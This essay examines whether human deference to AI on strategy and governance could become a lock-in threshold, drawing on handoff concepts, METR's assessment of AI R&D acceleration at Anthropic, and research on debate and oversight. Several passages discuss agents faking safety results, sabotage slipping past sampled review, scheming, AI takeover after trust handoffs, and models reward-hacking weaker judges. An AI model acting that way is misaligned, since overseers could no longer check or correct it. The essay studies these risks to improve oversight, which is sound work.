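# Human deference to AI judgment on strategy and governance as a possible lock-in threshold

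## What deference to AI means and what would make it a point of no return

Deference to AI means acting on an AI system's judgment because the system gave it, without being able to confirm it through one's own reasoning or evidence. People have long deferred to doctors, lawyers and other experts in this way. Political leaders, public institutions and AI safety researchers now take advice from AI systems, including on strategy and government, and they cannot check some of it. Some writers on AI fear that such reliance will become impossible to undo. If they are right, its start would be a lock-in threshold, a point after which returning to the earlier arrangement is no longer feasible.

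Suppose a head of government must choose between two treaties with a rival power, both of which aim to make advanced AI safe. Under the first, the slowdown treaty, the two countries forbid AI systems from rapidly building better AI systems, publish what goes on in their largest training data centers, and hold kill switches over each other's new computing hardware in case the deal breaks down. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes these terms, which come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China put off superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Under the second, the enforcement treaty, both countries build the terms into the AI systems that run their armies and police forces, so that neither can later break them. The philosopher William MacAskill describes such treaties,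 which could bind indefinitely, in the research group Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

The ministers disagree about which treaty to sign. An AI system with access to all the files recommends the enforcement treaty because it forecasts that the slowdown treaty would probably collapse within a few years. The forecast depends on a model of the rival government that nobody in the room can follow, but the system's record on smaller questions is excellent. The head of government signs the enforcement treaty.

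### Four uses of an AI system

The same system could have served the head of government in several ways, which differ in what the final decision rests on.

| Use | What happens in the treaty case | What the decision rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The system finds the clauses on inspections in both drafts | The drafts, which anyone can open |
| Checkable advice | The system warns that a clause contradicts an older treaty, and lawyers compare the two texts | The lawyers' reading |
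| Deference | The head of government signs because the system expects the slowdown treaty to collapse | The system's word |
| Decision by the AI | The system negotiates and concludes the treaty itself | The system's choice, perhaps with a human signature under it |

Advice is checkable if the recipient can establish its quality before or soon after acting, with much less effort than doing the work alone. A government could in theory test almost any recommendation by having its own staff repeat the whole analysis, but then it would have little use for the AI system. It could also wait to see whether a treaty holds, but that might take twenty years, and it has to decide whether to sign before then.

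Deference need not be total. A head of government may hear out the ministers, read the objections and hesitate for a week, and still defer if the system's recommendation tips the decision. A rough test is whether the head of government would have signed the slowdown treaty instead if the same system had recommended it with equal confidence. If so, the choice depended on the system. Nobody present could have caught a bad forecast, though the lawyers would have caught a false claim about a clause.

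### Earlier arguments about deferring to machines

This worry predates current AI systems. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed to checkers programs that could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. His main concern was speed, because people may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, when their criticism no longer matters. An off switch does not solve this, because the operator also needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. He also described a bottle factory that runs at maximum output and bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. The machines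 in these examples act directly, whereas a head of government with an AI adviser still makes the decisions. Wiener's example of a clever Greek slave with a duller Roman master is closer to advice, since the slave must often have dominated the master's actions while nominally serving him.

Later writers disagreed about whether deferring to AI is a mistake. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that people should keep making some decisions whatever computers can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours (EA Forum, *Principle of epistemic deference*). In *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, Tsai and Ku (2024) propose a middle way called epistemic heed, in which people use their own reason as far as they can while taking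 into account what the superintelligence tells them.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) rejects the view that a reliable system's answer should replace the user's own reasons altogether. Supporters of that view argue that if the system is right more often than the user, mixing in the user's judgment can only make the user wrong more often. Lange objects that a good track record tempts users to assume the system has already considered whatever they know. An AI's answers also tend to lack the hesitation or incoherence that reveals when a human expert is failing. Finally, a user who defers to an opaque answer gives up their own reasons without getting any to replace them.

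Lange prefers an account in which the user treats the AI's answer as one weighty reason among their own. The user defers by default, except when the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. This rule is sensible for reading X-rays but awkward for the treaty, because nobody has validated any system on how long AI treaties last. Under Lange's rule, the head of government ought to withhold deference, and would still have to make the decision with a divided cabinet.

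### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

People who plan for advanced AI usually call large-scale deference a "handoff." *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In a trust handoff, humans let AIs reach a position from which they could do decisive harm if they chose to. In a decision handoff, humans let AIs actually make the decisions, even if a human still signs off on them. Daniel Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the treaty scenario above.

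Handoffs of trust and of decisions both occur on a small scale in ordinary programming. A programmer who has an AI write most of a codebase, and who would not notice if it planted security holes, has handed over trust. A programmer who no longer chooses how to organize the files, and who accepts each suggestion unless it looks absurd at a two-second glance, has handed over decisions. On a large scale, a trust handoff means that AIs could plausibly take over the world if they tried, and a decision handoff means that they steer society while humans go along, as an oversight committee does in the project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo compares a decision handoff to a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but the vizier's views are a better guide to whether the kingdom will go to war.

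People can hand over trust to AIs long before they hand over decisions. AIs might control their own data centers while politicians still argue and issue orders that the AIs obey. The reverse order, in which AIs make all the important decisions under controls so good that they could never seize power, is possible but hard to picture. People also have a reason to keep making decisions after handing over trust. A board may be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or resist dismissal, and still not want to hire someone with different values and a greater appetite for risk. Kokotajlo expects powerful actors to hand over trust too early, while the risks are still high, and decisions too late, when human involvement mostly slows things down.

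One reader of the essay objected that these terms are vague. A company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, yet it would be odd to say the shareholders had handed over trust. If the term covers that case, anyone who automates an economy has handed over trust by definition, and two people can argue over whether to do so without knowing if they disagree. Kokotajlo treats both handoffs as matters of degree and agrees that they would ideally be easier to measure. The objection seems partly right, since there may be no date on which a country "hands off," but it applies less to narrower questions about one system and one set of decisions. For those questions, LessWrong's *Handoff* (2026), an entry in an online forum's reference pages, usefully lists ways in which cases differ, including how closely people still scrutinize the AI's decisions, which decisions it makes, who knows about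 the arrangement, and how easily people could reverse it.

Another reader suggested a third kind, "epistemic handoff," in which a president, for example, makes every decision personally but gets every briefing and analysis from a single AI. In the treaty case, the head of government might overrule the system and sign the slowdown treaty, and feel independent in doing so, even though everything the cabinet believes about the rival's intentions came from that system. Even briefings that seem merely informative are safe only while the recipient has some other way to confirm them. A leader with no other source is deferring to the AI about the facts even when rejecting its advice.

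Alignment researchers, who try to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, commonly use "deferring" in a narrower sense. This sense comes from the AI safety group Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Greenblatt and Stastny published in February 2026. The paper defines deferring to AIs as having them do virtually all of the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, managing outside risks such as rival projects or terrorists, and making strategic decisions. Deference is full when people trust the AIs with everything and would be in trouble if the AIs turned out to be badly misaligned. It can also be partial, with people keeping some of the tasks.

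Redwood Research's sense of deference is narrower than the ordinary one because it describes a whole program of work, chiefly inside an AI company. A head of government who takes an AI's word on one treaty defers only in the ordinary sense. Even under full deference in Redwood's sense, the AIs are supposed to remain corrigible, meaning willing to be corrected, changed or shut down by the people entitled to do so, and humans would still decide long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth. In a footnote, Greenblatt and Stastny allow that humans might also make the highest-level strategic decisions, with the AIs only advising. For most of the essay, they assume that the AIs are not scheming, or pretending to cooperate while hiding aims that conflict with those of their developers or users. They favor this kind of deference mainly for a developer in a hurry, with little lead time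 (the number of months the leading developer is ahead of its nearest rival).

### Critical junctures and lock-in

*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007), the standard statement of the concept in political science, defines a critical juncture as a fairly short period in which actors' choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. The period must be short compared with the process it sets off, so a decade may be a juncture for an outcome a century later but cannot be one for an outcome the following year. Choices must also have more influence during the period than before or after it.

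A juncture is also critical only for particular institutions or policies. A country's party system may pass through one while its constitution stays the same. "The arrival of AI advice" is therefore too vague a candidate, but control over a country's AI treaties is specific enough to study. A critical juncture also need not end in change. A government that seriously considers handing treaty policy to an AI and then declines has been through one, and a historian who leaves out such near misses will misjudge the cases where the handover went ahead.

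Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish critical junctures, brief periods in which choices matter most, from tipping points, where a cause accumulates slowly until it passes a threshold. Signing the enforcement treaty looks like a critical juncture. A ministry that consults an AI a little more each year, until its own analysts have gradually left for other jobs, is heading for a tipping point. Nobody may notice the tipping point until it is past, whereas people may see a critical juncture coming and argue about it.

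Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as who decides or by what values, becomes stable for a very long time. MacAskill finds the term awkward because it suggests a state nobody can leave, when some of the most important cases involve rulers who could change course but never do. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", for which Forethought sets three requirements: the effect could easily not have occurred, it lasts in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifespan, and it predictably changes how good or bad we should expect the long-run future to be.

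The best definition of lock-in that MacAskill knows of comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say a feature locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterward. The feature need not stay fixed. For example, whether the United States or China becomes dominant could matter for a very long time even if the winner's form of government later changes completely. A drawback of the definition is that it draws no sharp line between lock-in and lesser kinds of lasting influence.

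Forethought also argues that leaders who can secure their power for 10 years might use those years to secure another 20, and those to secure another 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity." If this can happen, the point of no return may come well before anyone has the technology to make an arrangement permanent, and an arrangement that everyone regards as temporary could already be past it. The argument shows that this is possible, but not that any particular government's use of AI advisers would let its leaders keep extending their power this way. Entrenched regimes have lost power many times before.

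### Three conditions for a lock-in threshold

A claim that deference is a lock-in threshold needs to be one that evidence could refute. For any given case it is true only if all of the following hold:

- the people who receive the advice cannot check it;
- the advice settles decisions that shape later decisions;
- withdrawal, meaning an end to the reliance and a return of the decision to people who are able to make it, soon becomes infeasible.

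Kokotajlo's example of small-scale handoff is a hospital that lets an AI manage much of its patients' care because the system is more competent than the staff. The doctors may be unable to check its judgments, and a malicious system could kill patients. The case still fails the test on two counts, because one patient's treatment does little to determine who will run the hospital next year, and the hospital can go back to its doctors as long as it still employs capable ones.

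The treaties are harder to classify. A head of government who chose the slowdown treaty on an AI's advice would be deferring just as deeply, and the treaty would shape policy for years. But it is designed so that the parties can undo it, so it would not meet the third condition, provided that the kill switches work and someone can still judge when to use them. The enforcement treaty appears to meet all three conditions, since its purpose is to stop either side from changing its mind. The amount of deference therefore does not determine whether a decision is a point of no return, because two leaders may trust the same system equally and only one may be unable to go back.

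Withdrawal can be infeasible even when it remains legal. A parliament may keep the legal power to take a decision back but have nobody left who could make it competently. One that could take the decision back tomorrow, but leaves it with AI because the results are good, has not crossed a threshold, though MacAskill would call the effect persistent if that contentment lasted long enough. Nardo (2026), in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, thinks AIs are likely enough to hand decisions back to people one day that human decision-making institutions should survive the handoff. A reader replied that institutions can remain formally intact while losing the competence to take over again. These positions imply different forecasts about organizations that have relied on AI for some years, so the third condition is at least partly observable.

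A country that cannot return to its old way of making decisions has crossed a threshold, but it is not necessarily locked in, because it may still change in other directions.

### Three groups that may defer

According to LessWrong, a handoff can happen at any scale, whether it is made by one person, a company, a government or humanity as a whole. Three groups matter most for strategy and governance, and the conditions apply differently to each.

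Political leaders make a few very large decisions, often only once each, and get little feedback until years later. They also have the authority to bind other people, including their successors. The danger for them is mostly that of the critical juncture, when one decision made on an AI's advice settles a great deal. But leaders usually have rival advisers, an opposition and a press, all with reasons to question the AI's recommendations.

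Institutions such as ministries, courts, armies and large companies make thousands of smaller decisions. Many can be checked individually, and mistakes tend to lead to complaints, appeals or losses. The third condition is the main concern here, because reliance on AI can grow without anyone choosing it, and the staff who could do the work without AI may retire and not be replaced.

Alignment researchers are few, and they know AI systems better than anyone else. They can run experiments on an AI adviser, whereas a head of government cannot run experiments on a treaty. But they would most like advice on whether the next generation of AI is safe to build and how to build it, and Redwood Research describes making further deference go well as open-ended work whose results people cannot check effectively. A mistake there could pass into the successor systems that ministers and generals would later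 consult. Deference by researchers is also the easiest kind to confuse with automated capabilities research, in which AI systems do most of the work of making AI systems more capable. Many alignment researchers work at companies pursuing such automation, but a company could automate much of this research without deferring to an AI on any question of strategy.

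## Telling deference apart from automated capabilities research

An AI company can have AI systems write its code, run its experiments and tune its models while its staff still choose what to build and when. Such a company delegates labor, and it can measure most of the results. Staff can check whether code runs, get a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) within hours, and see whether the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) is falling. If the AI systems do poor work, staff can usually tell from these measurements without taking the systems' word for it.

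When a company defers to an AI, it hands over the choice of direction. It may ask whether to train a larger model now or study the current one for another six months, and then do what the AI recommends. Feedback on such a choice is slow and often never comes, because nobody learns how the other choice would have turned out.

The line between deference and automated capabilities research is not sharp, because research involves many small choices of direction. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) makes such a choice when it tries a new training setting overnight, but people can tell from the loss by morning whether it chose well. If an agent recommends abandoning a whole approach to alignment, they have no comparable result to check. For any task, it helps to ask how soon a bad choice would show up in a result that the AI did not produce itself.

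Even a company that keeps every decision may hand over trust, in Kokotajlo's sense, because its tests will not catch every security hole.

### Four combinations

A company or government can have either arrangement without the other.

| | AI systems do little of the research | AI systems do most of the research |
|---|---|---|
| **People judge strategy for themselves** | A university group writes its own code and argues about what to study | A company's agents run the experiments, and a committee decides when to train a larger model |
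| **People take an AI's word on strategy** | A minister follows a chatbot's advice on an AI treaty | A company's agents run the experiments, and the committee approves whatever training plan they propose |

The university group may use AI to find papers or fix bugs, but its members can check the results. If they lost the AI, they would work more slowly but otherwise carry on as before.

In the company that automates its research but leaves strategy to people, the committee reads test results, hears arguments for and against waiting, and makes up its own mind. It may decide badly, but its members have reasons that others can dispute, and a new committee could take over the job.

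A minister in a country with no AI company might follow a commercial chatbot's recommendation to join a treaty because the argument sounds good and no one on staff can assess it. This kind of deference requires only a model that writes persuasive memos, so it can begin years before anyone automates AI research, even if the model's judgment is worse than a competent civil servant's. Someone who watched only the AI companies for signs of danger would miss it.

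A company that has handed both research work and strategic judgment to AI agents looks, from the outside, much like one that has handed over only the research work, because in both a committee still meets and signs the same forms. The difference would appear only if the agents proposed a bad plan, or if somebody asked the committee members whether they would have approved the opposite plan.

### Clymer's definition of passing the buck

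In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer proposed a definition that combines deference with automated research. Under it, a developer has "passed the buck" to AI when AI agents perform most of its internal AI software research and development and human oversight of those agents has little effect on safety. Clymer describes a hypothetical researcher whose agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks every day, about a day's work for 5,000 people. The researcher still presses a button to approve each deployment, but would not know if the agents were faking safety results.

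The first part of this definition can hold without the second. Suppose the agents spend all 10,000 tasks trying to lower the loss of a model whose size people have fixed. The staff keep some tests hidden from the agents, read a sample of the work, and allow no larger training run until the committee agrees. They can see whether the loss fell without reading all 10,000 reports. Oversight still matters, because without it the agents could start a larger run and nobody would stop them.

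Clymer's second part is close to deference, but it is about whether people would catch a danger, not whose judgment they act on. Leaders who set every goal by their own reasoning might still be unable to detect sabotage. Clymer plainly has capable agents in mind, though read literally, the second part would also cover agents too weak to do any harm, since oversight would have nothing to prevent.

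Clymer expects people's influence to decline continuously rather than end at a single moment. A company may have passed the buck to AI in practice while its procedures still give people the final say. In Capoccia and Kelemen's terms, this makes the handover more like a tipping point than a critical juncture.

### How far automation has gone

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.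 Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the numbers behind this estimate. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

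The estimate is fragile. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Much of the evidence that METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted more than half of that evidence, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it under the company's safety policy. One is a model that could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a comparable price. The other is an observed or expected doubling of pace, with two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate made in one, and with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. On November 2, 2026, the company told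 prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this second test, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones.

Anthropic does not think that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, meets the threshold or is close to replacing the company's researchers. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the pace threshold, earlier than Anthropic announced, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations lean toward thinking they had not.

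Doubling overall progress takes much more than a doubling of researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

1. Progress comes from training with more computing power and from better algorithms. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, so algorithms have to supply it. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress would have to triple for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
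2. Algorithmic progress depends in turn on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights them equally, progress grows with the square root of labor. Labor must then rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, and they now do so faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. This brings the estimate to roughly 10 times.

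Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, calls the result very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times from their internal models. On either figure, a manager who used to review a week of the team's work every Friday now has to review what would have been more than two months of work at the old pace.

None of this establishes who sets strategy at Anthropic. The index could grow twice as fast whether a company's leaders pick every project or approve whatever Claude suggests. Much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. Few tasks at a company have a less clear answer than choosing its direction. Anthropic's announcement is also about pace. The other route to its threshold would reveal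 more about who sets strategy, because a model that replaced every researcher would also replace the people who choose the projects.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for its sale of shares, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of stock. This puts people formally in control, but we can't tell from the founders' voting rights whose advice they follow.

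### Why research skill may come before strategic judgment

Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, something grades each attempt, and training makes the behavior that earned good grades more likely. A computer can grade code and mathematics continuously and at low cost. The method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A grader might have to wait twenty years to learn whether one piece of advice on an AI treaty was good. People could grade the advice by how sensible it sounds, but that would train the model to sound sensible whether or not its advice is good.

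Recent tests fit this explanation. In November 2026, METR added tasks that call for judgment to its regular evaluations. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Meanwhile, some of the models' other abilities kept improving exponentially.

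Two such tasks provide little evidence about strategy. These results, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), are for public models, and companies have stronger unreleased ones. The paper also describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. If that continues, people may become less able to check both the research labor and its direction.

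Companies also have a stronger commercial incentive to improve AI's research skill than its strategic judgment. A company can sell working code to almost anyone, and it can start using a better research agent itself the same week. Few customers want advice on whether a rival government will keep its word, and those who do cannot easily tell good advice from bad, so they may well pay for whatever sounds most confident.

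The gap between automating capabilities research and deferring to AI on strategy could still be short. A research project of several weeks involves many decisions about what to drop and what to pursue, and a model that learns to make them well may also become a better strategist. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. Leading research means choosing its direction, so on that forecast the two kinds of handover would happen within a year or so of each other. However, the forecast only extends a recent trend, and the data behind it may reflect labor more than judgment.

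If research skill does come first, even by a year, AI companies will go through a period in which their systems improve very quickly but give strategic advice no better than their staff's. People would have to make the most important decisions of that period themselves, with less time for each. They would be tempted to trust the systems on strategy because of the systems' excellent record in code and mathematics, but doing so would break Lange's rule against deferring outside a validated domain.

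By the time the models' judgment caught up, the models would also be more capable in other ways, including at scheming if they were inclined to it. Developers could try to avoid this by deliberately training judgment early and then taking advice from a weaker model that is easier to test. But skill at forecasting and planning would also help a scheming AI, or any group of people who want to seize power.

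### Does automation force deference?

One objection to separating deference from automated capabilities research is that they will happen together in practice. As AI systems do more of the research, people become the slow part of the process, and a company that wants to keep up its speed has to stop waiting for them.

Suppose that one cycle of research takes 100 days, and that people spend 10 of those days deciding what to try next and reviewing the results. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times as fast, the cycle takes 19 days, and people account for more than half of it. If AI does that work fifty times as fast, the cycle takes 11.8 days, and people account for 85 percent. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. When people must do a share *s* of the original work at the old speed and AI does the rest *k* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

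1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*),

which can never exceed 1/*s*. In this example the limit is 10, however good the AI becomes.

The review takes ten days throughout, but skipping it speeds a company up more as automation advances. Before automation, skipping review would have saved a tenth of the company's time, while at the end it would make the company more than six times as fast. The AI Futures Project expects that companies will probably never deliberately hand over control, but will continue until people are too slow to follow what is happening. Anthropic appears to see some such danger, since it warns in its filing that it may lose sight of processes that could become difficult for any group of people "to understand and control." It plans, in part, to record critical development work and have AI systems search the records for threats. People can investigate an alarm from such a system, but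 when it raises none, they have to rely on its judgment that nothing is wrong.

The evidence from Anthropic does not settle whether this is already happening. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. The published figures would look the same whether human review still takes up little of the schedule or staff already let a great deal through without reviewing it.

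One reply to this objection is that a developer can slow down. The company in the example could keep its ten days of review and still finish a cycle more than eight times as fast as it did before automation. It could also let its agents run experiments freely and take a month over each decision to train a larger model, since those decisions are much rarer. Automation means that waiting for human judgment holds up more research, but companies accept delays they think are worthwhile. The objection is also weak outside AI companies. The minister deferred to the chatbot without any automated research being involved, and would have had time to consult someone else.

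This reply is weaker when a rival is close behind. In the example, a competitor that skips review completes six cycles in the time the careful company completes one, which would soon erase a lead of a few months. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as indicating that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems come to improve themselves. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts METR's finding that Anthropic's development was running at twice its earlier pace with chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow the growth of model capabilities. A company can behave more cautiously than its prospectus suggests, but it would be acting against its own account of its interests.

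A developer also has to notice in time that it should slow down. Anthropic first warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had already happened, as Zinner found by comparing versions of the warning. Benchmarks measure models that researchers have already built. Estimates of Anthropic's speedup rose from at least 1.5 times to about 1.9 times over roughly six weeks in the autumn of 2026, partly because the later figure included internal models.

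Slowing down helps least when reviewers lack the ability, rather than the time, to judge a recommendation. A committee that cannot tell whether an AI's plan for aligning its successor is sound may be no better able to tell after a month than after a day. Unless it finds another way to test the plan in that time, it will still have to rely on the AI's judgment or decide without it.

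## Testing whether advice on strategy can be checked

A committee that receives a plan from an AI system has five main ways to test it. The table lists them roughly from strongest to weakest, along with the difficulty the committee would face in using each one to choose between the two AI treaties.

| Way of checking | What it needs | Difficulty in the treaty case |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the answer | A quick result that the adviser did not produce | The treaty may take twenty years to succeed or collapse |
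| Verify the steps | Reasoning that reviewers can follow and have time to read | The forecast depends on a model of the rival government that nobody can follow |
| Compare independent advisers | Advisers that make different mistakes | AI systems learn from much the same text |
| Test on past cases | Known outcomes that the adviser has not read about | There are few similar treaties, and the system has read about all of them |
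| Rely on the track record | Many earlier decisions of the same kind | There are hardly any |

### Checking the answer or the reasoning

The best way to check advice is to verify the answer itself, because then the adviser's skill and honesty don't matter. For example, a computer can check every line of a mathematical proof, even if the AI system that produced it was guessing or trying to deceive. Strategic advice can rarely be checked this way, because results come late and show only what happened under the option people chose.

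People may also disagree about what counts as a good result. If ten years of peace followed the enforcement treaty, a minister who cares most about preventing war might call the treaty a success. Another might call it a disaster because no later government can leave it, and more evidence would not settle their dispute.

The next best check is to go through the reasoning. Lawyers can check what the clauses mean, and engineers can check whether the kill switches work. But somebody still has to combine these findings into a judgment about what the rival will do, and none of the people involved can follow that part of the advice.

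Reading the reasoning also takes time. Clymer's hypothetical researcher has agents that complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, or 40,000 hours of work. If a person could review each task in twelve minutes, 5 percent of the time it represents, the reviews would take 2,000 hours a day, or 250 people working eight-hour days. Because the agents also work weekends, the company would need 350 people working five-day weeks.

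Twelve minutes is optimistic for reviewing the hardest work. Redwood Research expects that in messy conceptual fields, checking a project equivalent to several years of work could take people many months or even years, because they would need so much of the context that the work required. If review took as long as the work, 250 people could cover only one task in twenty. If they chose those tasks at random, they would almost certainly see a flaw shared by 100 of the day's tasks at least once, but they would miss a single sabotaged task 95 percent of the time.

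Clymer suggests that agents write up their research so that people can check each claim separately against its stated assumptions. Reviewers could then pick out the claims that look weak and ask an agent for the relevant records. This should work fairly well for a safety experiment, which leaves logs, but less well for a claim that a rival's leaders would rather break a treaty than lose face.

### Setting advisers against each other

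A second opinion is useful to the extent that the second adviser makes different mistakes. Suppose two advisers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on is right about 84 percent of the time. If they always make the same errors, the figure stays at 70 percent. Two copies of the same model make nearly the same errors, so their agreement adds little.

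Some researchers hope to make disagreement more informative through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge may miss a flaw alone but recognize it when an opponent points it out. Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy," in which a single system argues to the judge for one answer, right or wrong. A leader with one AI adviser is in a similar position to the judge in consultancy.

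Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran such experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange about them and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. It fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with a single adviser, a change that could easily be due to chance.

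Combining several people's answers after a debate, and giving confident answers more weight, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion among the participants did not improve on the results of the debate. Answers given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right three-quarters of the time, but they made up only about 28 percent of all answers.

These gains are real but modest. The debate group started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may be a return toward chance. Even the weighted votes were wrong about a third of the time.

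A single adviser may look better than a debate while the adviser is right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges assessed claims about Covid and the climate, and debate gave steadier results. A single adviser helped the judges more than debate did when it argued for the truth, but their accuracy fell sharply when it was confidently wrong.

A company that cannot spare 250 reviewers will want AI systems to do the judging. Carro and colleagues found that debate works less reliably with AI judges. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. AI judges on panels also tended to conform. When seven copies of one model discussed a case, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels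 of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. A ministry that uses a panel should therefore mix models from different developers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker model judge whether a stronger model's answers to programming or logic problems are correct. Adding a critic improved the judging in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that counts both wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

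The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairs, judges tended to summarize the critic's objections and treat them as evidence without checking them. When a critic names an input on which a computer program fails, the judge can work through it. But a critic of the enforcement treaty can only offer another opinion about the rival, and the head of government has no better way to check that opinion than to check the original advice.

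The gap in capability between judge and adviser also matters. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments by Engels and colleagues (2025) on four games, in which every oversight method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger, although debate held up best.

Advice is even harder to judge when the adviser has learned from the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google model on competition mathematics and rewarded it whenever a weaker model accepted its answer (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). The rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model had learned what the judge would accept. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also reports that AI judges of mathematics answers are easy to exploit this way.

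When Kenton and colleagues added a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. But the critic needed a 150-word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every case because the judge favored length.

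Kenton and colleagues could detect the problem in their experiment because they had an answer key, but a developer that trained a strategy adviser on officials' approval would not have one. The need for an answer key limits this whole line of research, since experimenters can score a judge only on questions whose answers somebody already knows.

### Testing on past cases

Developers can also test a new system on past research problems. Clymer proposes removing AI safety research from 2024, and perhaps 2025, from a model's training data and then asking the model to work on the same problems. If it reproduced many of the real results much faster than people did, that would be some evidence that it can compete with them on long projects. Clymer compares this to reading a job applicant's résumé, since conversations and short work trials reveal little about what someone can achieve over several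 years. The main drawback is cost, so a developer could probably run only a few such tests.

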